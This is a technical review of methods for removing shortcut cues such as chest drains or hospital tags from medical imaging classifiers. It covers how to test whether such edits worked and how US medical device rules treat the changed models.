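### Splitting the activation into two parts

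Müller and Berens's study compares rebalancing with methods that change what the encoder learns. Their encoder ends in an activation of only four numbers, which they split into a disease part, *z*₁, and a confounder part, *z*₂ ("confounder" is their word for the shortcut). One linear readout predicts the disease from *z*₁ and another predicts the shortcut from *z*₂. The training loss is

total loss = average of the two prediction losses + *λ* × *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

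where *D* measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. The confounder part gives the network a place to store the shortcut, and the penalty discourages it from storing a copy in the disease part. The team tried three versions of *D*.

- Distance correlation takes pairs of images and measures how far apart they are in *z*₁ and in *z*₂. It is high if pairs that are far apart in one part tend to be far apart in the other.
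- Mutual information is zero only if knowing one part reveals nothing about the other. An additional network estimates it by learning to tell genuine pairs, in which both parts come from the same image, from shuffled ones.
- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the overall distribution of values in the two parts.

The study also tested adversarial training, in which a second classifier learns to predict the shortcut from the whole, unsplit activation. At the same time, the encoder learns to make that classifier fail and the disease readout succeed.

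One medical task was to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The other was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans. Its shortcut was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail. In both training sets, 95% of the images followed the correlation between the shortcut and the diagnosis.

The table gives the AUROC for the disease on the original and inverted test sets. It also gives a simple classifier's accuracy at predicting the shortcut from the disease part of the activation or, after adversarial training, from the whole activation. The ideal accuracy is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

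| Training | X-rays, original test | X-rays, inverted test | Sex readable | Eye scans, inverted test | Filter readable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 79% | 46% | 85% | 74% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 88% | 84% | 67% | 90% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 83% | 64% | 69% | 93% | 76% |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 85% | 72% | 61% | 92% | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 79% | 49% | 76% | 88% | 77% |
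| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 88% | 85% | 54% | 98% | 55% |
| Mutual information | 88% | 85% | 52% | 97% | 53% |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 86% | 84% | 50% | 97% | 54% |
| Mean discrepancy | 74% | 49% | 82% | 82% | 88% |
| Mean discrepancy + rebalancing | 82% | 77% | 60% | 93% | 96% |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone raised the inverted AUROC from 46% to 84%. The best splitting methods reached 85%, a difference well within the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 3 to 5 points). On the eye scans, distance correlation with rebalancing scored 98%, compared with 90% for rebalancing alone. Scores varied by 9 points between runs with rebalancing alone, but hardly at all with the combination. All methods scored 98% or 99% on the original eye scans, none of which had the filter, so an ordinary test would have revealed no difference.

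After rebalancing, the filter could still be read from the network's activations with 80% accuracy, slightly below the 84% after ordinary training, yet AUROC on the inverted test rose by 16 points. The network still encoded the shortcut but relied on it much less. That may be enough for a developer who wants correct diagnoses, though a new readout trained later on the same activations could use the filter.

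On its own, distance correlation barely helped on the X-rays, probably because the penalty conflicts with the task. In the unbalanced training data, sex predicts the disease 95% of the time, so even a disease part that represents only the disease correlates with sex. Penalizing that correlation pushes the network away from the right answer. Rebalancing removes the conflict by making sex and disease unrelated in the training data. Mutual information worked without rebalancing, so the conflict can be overcome, but training on the X-rays took 52 minutes. Distance correlation with rebalancing took three minutes, rebalancing alone took two, and ordinary training took six.

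Mean discrepancy separated the parts poorly. Müller and Berens suspect that it is sensitive to how the activations are distributed. A more basic weakness is that their formula checks whether the two parts have similar distributions, which they would if *z*₁ were an exact copy of *z*₂.

How much these methods helped depended on how strong the shortcut was. On the eye scans, they clearly improved results only when at least 90% of the training images followed the correlation, with gains of up to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

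### More than one shortcut

Müller and Berens corrected for one known shortcut at a time, but a network that can no longer use one shortcut may rely on another. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extended splitting by mutual information to several shortcuts. In one experiment, both sex and age predicted fluid around the lungs in the training X-rays. On an inverted test set, accuracy was 43% after ordinary training and 51% for networks that separated out only one of the two shortcuts. MIMM-X, which separates out both, and rebalancing each reached 70%.

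In another experiment, the networks classified people as younger or older from brain scans, with sex and the source of the scan as shortcuts. MIMM-X was slightly better than rebalancing on the inverted test set (83% against 82%) and worse on the balanced one (83% against 87%). Its main advantage was a smaller training set, since rebalancing increased the set's size by 224%. Each additional shortcut doubles the number of groups, so the smallest groups shrink and oversampling has to repeat their images more often.

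### Scarce data and strong shortcuts

Müller and Berens had thousands of training images, so even 5% provided many counterexamples. Delzer and Bender tested five corrections with far fewer counterexamples. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with only eight in the smallest group, and the validation sets had two from that group. The corrections were last-layer retraining, Group DRO, projection (P-ClArC) followed by retraining, the gradient penalty (RR-ClArC) and counterfactual knowledge distillation.

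Counterfactual distillation generates its own counterexamples:

1. An image generator alters each training image as little as possible until the biased model changes its prediction.
2. A teacher, ideally a medical expert, judges whether the diagnosis has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the altered image gets the original label and joins the training data.
4. The developer retrains the model on the enlarged dataset.

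Suppose the generator erases the drain from an X-ray of a collapsed lung and the model switches to "no pneumothorax". A radiologist would still label the lung as collapsed, so the altered image becomes an example of an untreated patient with a collapsed lung. The method can therefore work even when the training data has no images from a group. Delzer and Bender replaced the expert with a network trained on unbiased data, which a developer wouldn't have. An expert would have had to judge four altered versions of each image, about 4,000 per dataset.

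Two of the nine datasets contained images of lymph node tissue from two hospitals. In one dataset, the hospital predicted both healthy and cancerous tissue. In the other, healthy tissue came equally from both hospitals, but 98% of the cancerous tissue came from one. A third medical dataset had 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, whose size was a shortcut for their stage of development. The other six datasets contained artificial squares or faces.

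Each cell in the table gives the average accuracy of the four groups, then the worst-group accuracy. All results use correct shortcut labels. The last column is the mean over the six non-medical datasets.

| Correction | Lymph nodes, both classes skewed | Lymph nodes, cancer skewed | Follicles | Non-medical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.3% / 9.2% | 75.4% / 42.1% | 72.5% / 48.1% | 63.1% / 16.8% |
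| Last layer retrained | 63.2% / 23.0% | 81.8% / 60.5% | 82.7% / 70.8% | 65.3% / 28.0% |
| Group DRO | 72.6% / 53.9% | 81.0% / 75.6% | 79.2% / 66.7% | 68.2% / 39.8% |
| Projection | 72.1% / 62.6% | 81.5% / 65.3% | 76.6% / 66.7% | 74.5% / 39.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 81.3% / 68.7% | 75.1% / 54.9% | 79.8% / 66.7% | 79.1% / 59.1% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 78.7% / 45.9% | 75.4% / 36.2% | 83.9% / 66.7% | 86.4% / 70.3% |

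Delzer and Bender report an advantage for explanation-based methods (the last three rows), especially counterfactual distillation, but it is clear only on the non-medical images. Averaged over the three medical datasets, group accuracy was between 76% and 79% for all five corrections. Worst-group accuracy was highest for Group DRO, at 65%, and lowest for counterfactual distillation, at 50%. Three datasets, two of them made from the same tissue collection, are too few to establish a new ranking, but they do show that results on squares and faces do not reliably predict results on medical images.

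Last-layer retraining usually had only 32 images to learn from, and the network had typically memorised them already. It did best on the follicles, where it had 372 images and the network initially classified only 82% of them correctly. The researchers took the retraining images from the original training data so that every method had the same information, but new images would probably have helped.

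Counterfactual distillation did not improve average accuracy on the second lymph node dataset. Delzer and Bender looked at the altered tissue images but couldn't tell what had gone wrong, because judging such images takes a pathologist's knowledge.

Methods with more settings were harder to tune. With two validation images in the smallest group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a long search will find settings that get both images right by luck. On the follicles, the projection chosen this way scored 76.6% on the test set, while one that differed only in using the pattern CAV would have scored 81.1%. The gradient penalty was especially sensitive to the shortcut labels. When these came from clustered heatmaps instead of being correct, its average accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected model's.

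With projection, retraining typically took one to two minutes. The gradient penalty sometimes needed more than 200 passes through the training data, and Group DRO more than 1,000. There were so few images, however, that no Group DRO run took more than two hours. Counterfactual distillation required the most computation because it also needs an image generator.

### Corrections at other hospitals

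A correction that works on one hospital's images may not work on another's. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-Ray Classification Under Distribution Shift* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests five correction methods on the original data and on data from five external hospitals. The methods reduced the differences in error rates between patient groups on the original data, but the improvement often disappeared at the external hospitals.

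The published follow-up, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four patient characteristics (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined) and six training methods. The methods included ordinary training, resampling, Group DRO and two kinds of adversarial training. For each network, the study measured how much more often the network missed disease in one group of patients than in another.

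On MIMIC-CXR, ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap with little change in AUROC. The team then checked whether networks with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR also had smaller gaps on other collections, for 16 combinations of task and characteristic. In five combinations, networks with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. AUROC on MIMIC-CXR predicted AUROC on the other collections well in all 16 combinations.

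For most groups of patients, the hospitals differed significantly in disease prevalence and in the images themselves. A correction fitted to one hospital's differences can therefore be wrong for another's. This study didn't test projection or sparse features, but a shortcut direction estimated from one hospital's images could have the same weakness.

Closing the gap also had a drawback at the original hospital, where networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups when recognising X-rays without any finding.

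Networks that encoded less information about patients' age, sex or race were often the fairest at other hospitals. This is a correlation among trained networks, so although it seems to favour removing such information from the activations, doing so may have other effects. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that removal is likely to harm performance in all groups without guaranteeing equal treatment. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that it can also create new bias. Both concerns apply more to cues with medical meaning than to a hospital's tag.

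### Choosing between the fixes

If the training images include enough counterexamples and someone has labelled the shortcut, rebalancing the data is the obvious first choice, because it takes little work and more elaborate methods were only slightly better on X-rays. Editing the model's internals is more useful if the developer no longer has the training data, can't retrain the encoder, or has almost no counterexamples.

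The table lists the main fixes with an example of each one's effect. "Clean" means the original test set or images without the shortcut, and "shifted" means images on which the shortcut misleads the model. For the three methods marked with an asterisk, the figures are average and worst-group accuracy instead. Each row shows how a fix changed its own starting model. The rows can't be used to rank the fixes, because the experiments used different images, measures and shortcuts.

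| Fix | Labels needed | Training data needed | Retraining | Clean | Shifted | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebalancing | Disease and shortcut, all images | All | Whole network | 79% → 88% | 46% → 84% | X-rays, Müller and Berens |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | Disease and shortcut, all images | All | Whole network | 79% → 88% | 46% → 85% | X-rays, Müller and Berens |
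| Group DRO* | Disease and shortcut, all images | All | Whole network, slow | 55% → 73% | 9% → 54% | Lymph nodes, Delzer and Bender |
| Last-layer retraining* | Disease and shortcut, balanced set | Small balanced set | Last layer, minutes | 55% → 63% | 9% → 23% | Lymph nodes, Delzer and Bender |
| Counterfactual distillation* | Disease; expert's verdict on altered images | All | Image generator and last layer | 55% → 79% | 9% → 46% | Lymph nodes, Delzer and Bender |
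| Synthetic images | Disease; expert check of a sample | All, plus generated images | Whole network | 77% → 96% | 78% → 81% (Spanish hospital) | Fluid in the lungs, Cooke and colleagues |
| Cropping | Position of the cue or organ | None | None | Not tested | 92% → 99% | Ink beside moles, marketed network |
| Projection | Shortcut, sample of images | Sample | None, or readout only | 87% → 82% | 28% → 59% | Skin, Pahde and colleagues |
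| Reactive projection | Shortcut, sample of images | Sample | None | 87% → 87% | 28% → 60% | Skin, Pahde and colleagues |
| Removing sparse features | None, or a small sample | Unlabelled images | Sparse autoencoder only | Almost unchanged | 42% → 68% | Skin, Yalavarthi and colleagues |
| Gradient penalty | Disease; shortcut in a sample | Images for retraining | Later layers | 82% → 79% | 57% → 71% | Skin, Dreyer and colleagues |

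## Testing whether an edit has worked

The figures in the table above come from different kinds of tests, and an edited model can pass one and fail another. A developer can first measure accuracy in each group of patients, then change the mix of groups, then change the cue within single images, and finally test the model on clean images, images from other hospitals and other shortcuts.

### Accuracy in every group

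Accuracy for each combination of disease and shortcut shows where a model fails but not why. A model that ignores chest drains may still do worse on patients without one if their pneumothoraces are smaller.

How much the result means depends on the number of patients. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* patients, the approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In the drain experiment by Fel and colleagues, each of the four test groups had 25 patients, and worst-group accuracy after training on balanced data was 56%. The 95% confidence interval is about ±19 percentage points, so the true accuracy in that group could be anywhere from 37% to 75%. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 380 patients per group (1.96² × 0.56 × 0.44 / 0.05²), or 1,520 in total.

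This takes more work for rare groups. In the invented hospital, only 1% of X-rays show a drain without a pneumothorax, so a random sample would need about 38,000 X-rays to include 380 of them. Searching the archive for such patients takes less work. The model's accuracy on a group doesn't depend on how common the group is, so the search doesn't bias the result unless it over-represents easy cases. A developer who still can't find enough cases should report the wide interval.

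The formula is less reliable for the smallest groups. In simulations, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that 95% intervals of this type contained the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 patients and 95.6% with 200. The formula also gives a margin of error of zero for any perfect score, even 25 correct answers out of 25. For the same result, the Wilson interval, which the software toolbox *meval* (2025) uses for accuracy, gives 87% to 100%.

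*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that about 1,000 cases are typically enough to narrow the confidence interval for balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) to a total width of 5 points, but that AUROC needs more cases to reach the same width.

Worst-group accuracy also tends to be underestimated in small samples, because it is the lowest of several noisy figures. If a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of four groups of 25 patients, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 60%.

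Running a model on the same images before and after an edit makes the comparison easier, because only the patients whose result changes matter. A sample of 25 patients is still small, however. If an edit corrects six errors and introduces one, accuracy rises by 20 points, but if corrections and new errors were equally likely, seven changes would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, one time in eight.

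### Choosing the settings of an edit

A developer needs a validation set to choose the layer, direction and strength of an edit. If the shortcut also works on that set, the unedited model will score higher than the edited one. In the invented hospital, the unedited detector is right on 97.8% of all images but only 40% of its worst group. A detector that ignores drains and is right on 90% of every group scores lower overall, so a developer who goes by overall accuracy will keep the unedited one.

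Giving every group equal weight in the validation score removes this preference, but it can't make up for having too few patients in a group, as Delzer and Bender found when their smallest group had two images. The chosen setting's score is also likely to be too high, because the developer chose the setting for its high score. The final test therefore needs other patients, whose images weren't used to estimate the direction or choose the settings.

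### Balanced and inverted test sets

A model's accuracy on any mix of the four groups is the weighted average of its group accuracies. The invented detector is 97.8% accurate on the original mix, 72% on a balanced one and 50% on an inverted one. A model that ignores drains has the same accuracy on all three mixes if the groups are equally difficult.

The comparison can also show that an edit has gone too far. A model that treats a drain as evidence *against* pneumothorax will do better on the inverted set than on the original, so a developer who reports only the inverted result could mistake overcorrection for success.

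AUROC can't be calculated from group accuracies, because it compares scores across groups. It can also fail to show harm at a fixed cut-off, as with the surgical ink beside moles, so both AUROC and group accuracies are worth reporting.

### Changing the cue in the same image

Comparisons across a test set involve different patients, who may differ in more than the cue. Changing the cue within one image avoids this problem and gives the most direct evidence of whether the model relies on it.

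In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw chest X-rays as if the beam had passed through the patient in the opposite direction. They used the redrawn images to test ten models for detecting fluid around the lungs, each trained with a different strength of correlation between beam direction and diagnosis. Switching the direction changed 11% of predictions when there was no correlation in training and 47% when the correlation was strongest. AUROC on real images stayed between 72% and 84% across all ten models, so it gave little sign that models were relying on beam direction.

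The 11% shows that some predictions change even when the model had no shortcut to learn. Generators often alter more than the cue. For example, Cooke and colleagues' tool also made hearts look enlarged. After Xing and colleagues switched the cue in their images, a separate classifier's prediction about fluid matched the original label only 73% of the time. Classifier error probably explains some of the mismatch, but the generator may also have changed the visible signs of disease.

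A placebo edit helps to separate the effect of removing a shortcut from the effect of altering the image. In experiments on everyday photographs, Alavi (*Peel, Don't Whack*, 2026) first judged edits against simple controls such as cropping, and 10 of 30 placebos looked like shortcuts. None did when the controls were edits of the same kind, such as swapping one background for a similar one. For a chest drain, a suitable placebo might erase a strip of the same size elsewhere in the X-ray.

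Removing a cue tests a model in the same way as adding one. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) built a tool that paints over text on X-rays. A model trained on the original images to recognise the beam's direction became significantly less accurate when the tool removed the text, whereas models trained without text did well. The tool mistakenly painted over part of the lungs in about 0.5% of X-rays.

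Measuring the change in the score is better than counting changed predictions. Suppose a detector adds 2 points each for a drain, ECG leads and the word "portable", then subtracts 3, and predicts disease if the result is positive. An X-ray with all three cues scores 3. Erasing any one of them lowers the score to 1, which is still positive, so no single erasure changes the prediction even though the detector uses only shortcuts. Alavi observed this in a network with eight artificial shortcuts. By counting changed predictions, Alavi found no shortcuts in three of five training runs, but found all eight by measuring changes in the score.

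### Clean images

Accuracy on images without the shortcut shows whether an edit has caused collateral damage, as plain projection did in VGG16. The original test set is a poor substitute because the shortcut raises accuracy there, and a successful edit removes that gain. In Alavi's experiment with cats, dogs and four artificial shortcuts, ordinary training reached 99.2% on the original mix, but a model using only the animals could reach only about 73%. Removing the shortcuts should therefore lower accuracy towards 73%.

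If a model reports several diagnoses, its performance on clean images needs to be checked for each one. This check doesn't show whether the shortcut is gone, because an unedited model can also do very well on clean images.

### Unseen hospitals and scanners

Data from other hospitals can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. One network, a DenseNet-121, had an average AUROC of 86% on NIH data and 82% on Stanford data for the findings those datasets shared. For the findings shared by the NIH and Hanoi datasets, its average rose from 83% to 89% in Hanoi, where the labels were probably more accurate.

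The cut-offs transferred much less well. With cut-offs chosen on NIH data, the network found 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the NIH but 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford images well. An edit can also shift a model's scores, so the model may need a new cut-off after the edit and another at each hospital that uses it.

Outside data rarely contains enough patients to test a shortcut by group. The Stanford set had 16 X-rays with a pneumothorax and the Hanoi set had 18. If a detector finds half of 16 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about ±25 points, and splitting the patients by whether they have a drain widens it further. As DeGrave and colleagues warned, an external test also fails to detect a shortcut that predicts the disease at both hospitals.

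### Other shortcuts that take over

Removing one shortcut can make a model's dependence on another more harmful. Suppose a detector reports pneumothorax when an image scores above zero. It adds 2 points for a visible lung edge and 1.5 for a chest drain, and subtracts 3 for the tag of a hospital where the disease is rare. An image with all three features scores 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the detector correctly reports the patient's collapsed lung. If an edit removes the drain's contribution, which had offset part of the tag's, the score falls to −1 and the detector misses the disease.

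The patient for whom both cues are misleading moves from −2.5 to −1, so the worst case improves while another group gets worse. Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

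A developer therefore has to report results for every group, including those defined by combinations of cues. Disease, drain and tag, each present or absent, make eight groups, so testing 380 patients per group would require 3,040 patients.

Unknown shortcuts are harder to test for, because the usual evaluation covers only the cue that the developer set out to remove, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out. Methods that rank the concepts a model uses can suggest other shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that when a model was asked to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, one of the top concepts was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and ECG leads.

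Another approach is to compare the images a model gets wrong with those it classifies confidently, and have a language model describe the difference. In one of Alavi's runs on the bird photographs, this method found the watermark only after the network had stopped using the background, so the comparison is worth repeating after each edit.

### Hiding the part of the image that shows the disease

Masking requires knowing where the disease should be visible, but not guessing which cue the model uses. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) applied it to 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish collection PadChest. They trained networks on whole images, on images showing only the lungs, and on images with the lungs blacked out. For some networks, they blacked out a rectangle covering the lungs so that the mask's outline could not reveal the lungs' shape.

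Networks trained and tested on X-rays with a rectangle covering the lungs still detected pneumonia with an AUROC of at least 74%. A model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the beam reached an AUROC of 60%. For all five conditions tested, networks trained on whole X-rays did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. A radiology resident who looked at images with the lungs hidden found only 2 of the 35 conditions present.

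This is strong evidence of shortcuts, although some of the performance may be legitimate. An enlarged heart remains visible when a mask follows the outline of the lungs, and fluid around the lungs can extend past the mask. The network trained on whole X-rays may also have done badly on cut-out lungs partly because its training images included none.

Masking produced no such warning sign on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and particularly how much of the disc its central hollow takes up. The AUROC was 68% on whole photographs, 78% with only the disc visible and 58% with the disc hidden, roughly as expected from a network that uses the right evidence.

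The team then enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only. The AUROC of the network trained on discs rose to 100% at the smallest enlargement, although disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. The enlarged cut-outs also included a rim of surrounding tissue, so the network may have responded to that too. The test showed that the network responded to something other than the hollow, which its earlier AUROC and the masking had not shown.

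### Why a cleaner heatmap is not proof

Sourget and colleagues' heatmaps of the glaucoma network highlighted the optic disc, but they would have done so whether the network used the disc's hollow or its size. Similarly, after an edit, the highlighted area may move from a drain to the lung while the model still uses the wrong property of the lung.

Chapagai and colleagues tested how well a plausible heatmap indicates a correct prediction, using 303,768 decisions per network. They divided the share of the heatmap inside the chest by the share of the image the chest occupied, so a score above 1 means the heatmap concentrates on the chest. If plausible heatmaps accompanied correct predictions, this score would separate correct positive findings from false ones.

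On the NIH images, the heatmap score identified the model's errors with an AUROC of 48% for DenseNet-121 and 52% for a vision transformer, both close to chance (50%). The distance between the model's score and its cut-off gave 65% and 66%. On the Hanoi images, the heatmap score was informative for DenseNet-121, at 62%, but the distance from the cut-off was still better, at 69%. The study looked at errors in general, not at edited shortcuts, but a developer who accepts an edit because the heatmaps look better also assumes that heatmaps show whether a model's predictions are reliable.

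### Why a failed probe is not proof

A probe (a new classifier trained on the activations) may miss a shortcut that remains in another form, such as the nonlinear traces that linear erasure leaves.

Suppose an encoder reduces each X-ray to a single number, 3 × disease + drain, where each term is 1 if present and −1 if absent. X-rays with both get 4, those with only disease get 2, those with only a drain get −2, and those with neither get −4. A probe that predicts a drain whenever the number is positive is right for two of the four groups, no better than guessing, even though adding a drain raises the number by 2. A probe with its cut-off at 3 would be right for three groups.

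Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, describe a failure of this kind in adversarial training, where the encoder is trained to make a probe fail. They show mathematically, and in experiments mostly on text, that a probe tends to use features of the main task that are correlated with the shortcut, so an edit based on the probe can remove those features instead of the shortcut. In some cases, projection made a classifier start using a feature it had previously ignored, which is a reason to test reliance before an edit as well as after.

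Testing an edit with several kinds of probe helps, because one may recover more of the erased concept than another. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) found that, after a concept was erased from one set of text activations, a small neural network could recover it with 52.9% accuracy, while a method that compares each activation with its nearest neighbours reached 57.3%. Always guessing the more common answer would give 50.1%.

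Even a perfect probe would measure whether a model encodes a feature, not whether the model relies on it. In a language model tested in *LEACE* (2023), probes predicted parts of speech best from earlier layers, but erasing part-of-speech information affected the model most at layer 11.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes the cue

Brown and colleagues developed shortcut testing to check whether networks that encode age more strongly also have larger differences in error rates between ages. They gave a chest X-ray network a second readout that predicted the patient's age. During training, this readout could push the encoder to represent age more strongly or, with its training signal reversed, less strongly. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, and the resulting 125 networks encoded age to different degrees.

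| Training data for fluid around the lungs | Rank correlation between error in reading age and unequal performance |
| --- | --- |
| Original | −0.22 |
| Biased (patients with fluid about 11 years older) | −0.67 |
| Balanced | 0.12 (not significant) |

A larger error means weaker encoding, so a negative correlation indicates a shortcut. The original data produced a weak shortcut, even though patients with fluid were only about three years older on average.

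In a network for skin conditions, by contrast, changing the encoding of age had no significant effect on how much its performance on acne varied with patients' age. That performance varied by up to 53% per decade, the network encoded age strongly, and patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. The variation probably had another cause, such as acne looking different in older patients, and an edit that removed age would not have fixed it.

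The test shows whether a shortcut is present but not how strong it is. It can mislead if the networks don't differ enough in their encoding, or if some groups are too small to measure performance reliably. It evaluates a training method and can't certify a single finished model. A developer could still adapt the test by applying an edit at several strengths and checking whether the differences between groups shrink as the edit gets stronger.

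### CRoMa for pathology encoders

For foundation models, a developer may want a warning before training any readout. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* introduced the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), which compares two distances for each tissue patch:

CRoMa = (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₂ + *d*₁)

Here *d*₁ is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from other medical centres, and *d*₂ is the average distance to the five nearest with a different diagnosis from the same centre. If *d*₁ is 0.2 and *d*₂ is 0.3, CRoMa is 0.2. A negative value means that the centre affects which patches are nearby more than the disease does.

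Across 20 encoders and 20,400 lymph node patches, the median score ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH. Although Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median, 13% of patches scored at or below zero for Virchow2, compared with 23% for CONCH. Earlier indices gave one figure per model, so they could not show this variation between patches.

CRoMa also predicted how much performance encoders would lose when the researchers trained readouts on data in which the centre increasingly predicted the diagnosis. Encoders with higher medians lost less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets. At centres absent from the readouts' training data, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.85.

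A developer could calculate CRoMa before and after projecting a hospital's signature out of an encoder's activations. The score would not change if the developer retrained only the readout, even if the new readout ignored the hospital completely. CRoMa also requires a label for each suspected cue and, as its creators acknowledge, does not replace testing at other hospitals.

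## What medical device rules require when a model is edited

An edited model that passes these tests may still not be legal to install in hospitals. Diagnostic software is a medical device, and regulators control changes to it as well as its first release. The rules differ between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

Suppose a company sells a pneumothorax detector that moves suspicious emergency X-rays to the top of the radiologist's list. Like the invented detector described earlier, it finds 93% of collapsed lungs overall but only 40% of those in patients without a chest drain. After discovering that the detector relies on drains, the company wants to subtract the drain direction from the activations, as P-ClArC does.

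### When a software change needs a new US submission

Most imaging software reaches the US market through a 510(k), a submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) showing that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Under a binding regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a later change needs a new 510(k) if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in the intended use.

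The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how the agency interprets this test. The document is final but, like all FDA guidance, not binding, so a company can take another approach that satisfies the law. The agency treats every software modification as a design change, even if the company calls it a patch, a bug fix or a tweak. Subtracting a direction therefore counts as a change to the device, even if the model's weights stay the same.

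A design change doesn't always need a new 510(k). For many changes, the FDA relies on the company's quality system, under which the company must review, test and document every change and make the records available to inspectors. The company decides whether a change needs a new 510(k), but an inspector may later disagree.

The drain edit seems likely to require a new 510(k). The FDA writes that one is likely required if a company changes a device with the intention of significantly affecting its safety or effectiveness, and one of its examples is a change made to mitigate a known risk. The company wants to make the edit because the detector misses untreated collapsed lungs, a risk it already knows about when it starts work.

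The cleared detector relied on drains, so the edit creates a version that the FDA has never reviewed. The company could argue that it is only restoring the detector to what it should have been. When the FDA published a draft of the guidance in 2016, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that returning software to the specifications of its most recently cleared version would most likely not need a new 510(k). That would apply if an update had introduced the reliance on drains and the company reinstalled the earlier version.

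The draft also contained a flowchart for changes that can't be judged by their purpose alone. According to the trade magazine MPO, one question in the flowchart was whether a change could significantly affect clinical functionality or performance specifications directly associated with the intended use. An edit that changes which patients the detector flags would probably meet that criterion too.

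The FDA also tells companies to consider unintended consequences, such as when an operating system upgrade disturbs other parts of the device. Editing a model can similarly harm any other diagnoses that use the same encoder. Applying the edit only to the input of the pneumothorax readout protects those diagnoses. This doesn't remove the need for a new 510(k), but it reduces what the company has to retest.

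If a change needs a new 510(k), the company may not distribute the changed device until the FDA clears it. The 2017 guidance also covers devices subject to 510(k) requirements that entered the market through De Novo classification, a route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk device. Devices that needed premarket approval (PMA), the strictest route, have separate rules for changes.

### Changes approved in advance

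A company can avoid a new submission for each update if the FDA has already authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes future changes and how the company will test them. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over these plans in the 2022 Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, RAPS reported. The agency has since authorised plans for devices in the 510(k), De Novo and PMA routes, according to the news site Healthcare Dive.

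The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which the agency finalized in August 2025. A plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance also covers labelling, quality system duties and the cases in which a modification still requires a new submission, according to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

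The protocol has to include acceptance criteria set in advance, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA divided the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and called for each modification to be linked to the part of the protocol that covers it. The following table gives an invented example of what a plan for the drain might contain. No official text gives thresholds for such an edit.

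| Part of the plan | Possible content for the drain |
| --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | Re-estimate the drain direction, update the projection at one named layer and retrain the last layer. The encoder stays fixed. |
| Data management | At least 150 new X-rays for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, with radiologists labelling the drains. Other patients supply the test images. |
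| Retraining | A fixed method for estimating the direction, and fixed limits on the settings |
| Performance evaluation | Release only if sensitivity without a drain is reliably above 80% and false alarms stay below a set limit |
| Update procedures | A new version number, a notice to users and a way to restore the old version |
| Impact assessment | Fewer missed untreated patients, weighed against more false alarms and possible loss of diagnostic information |

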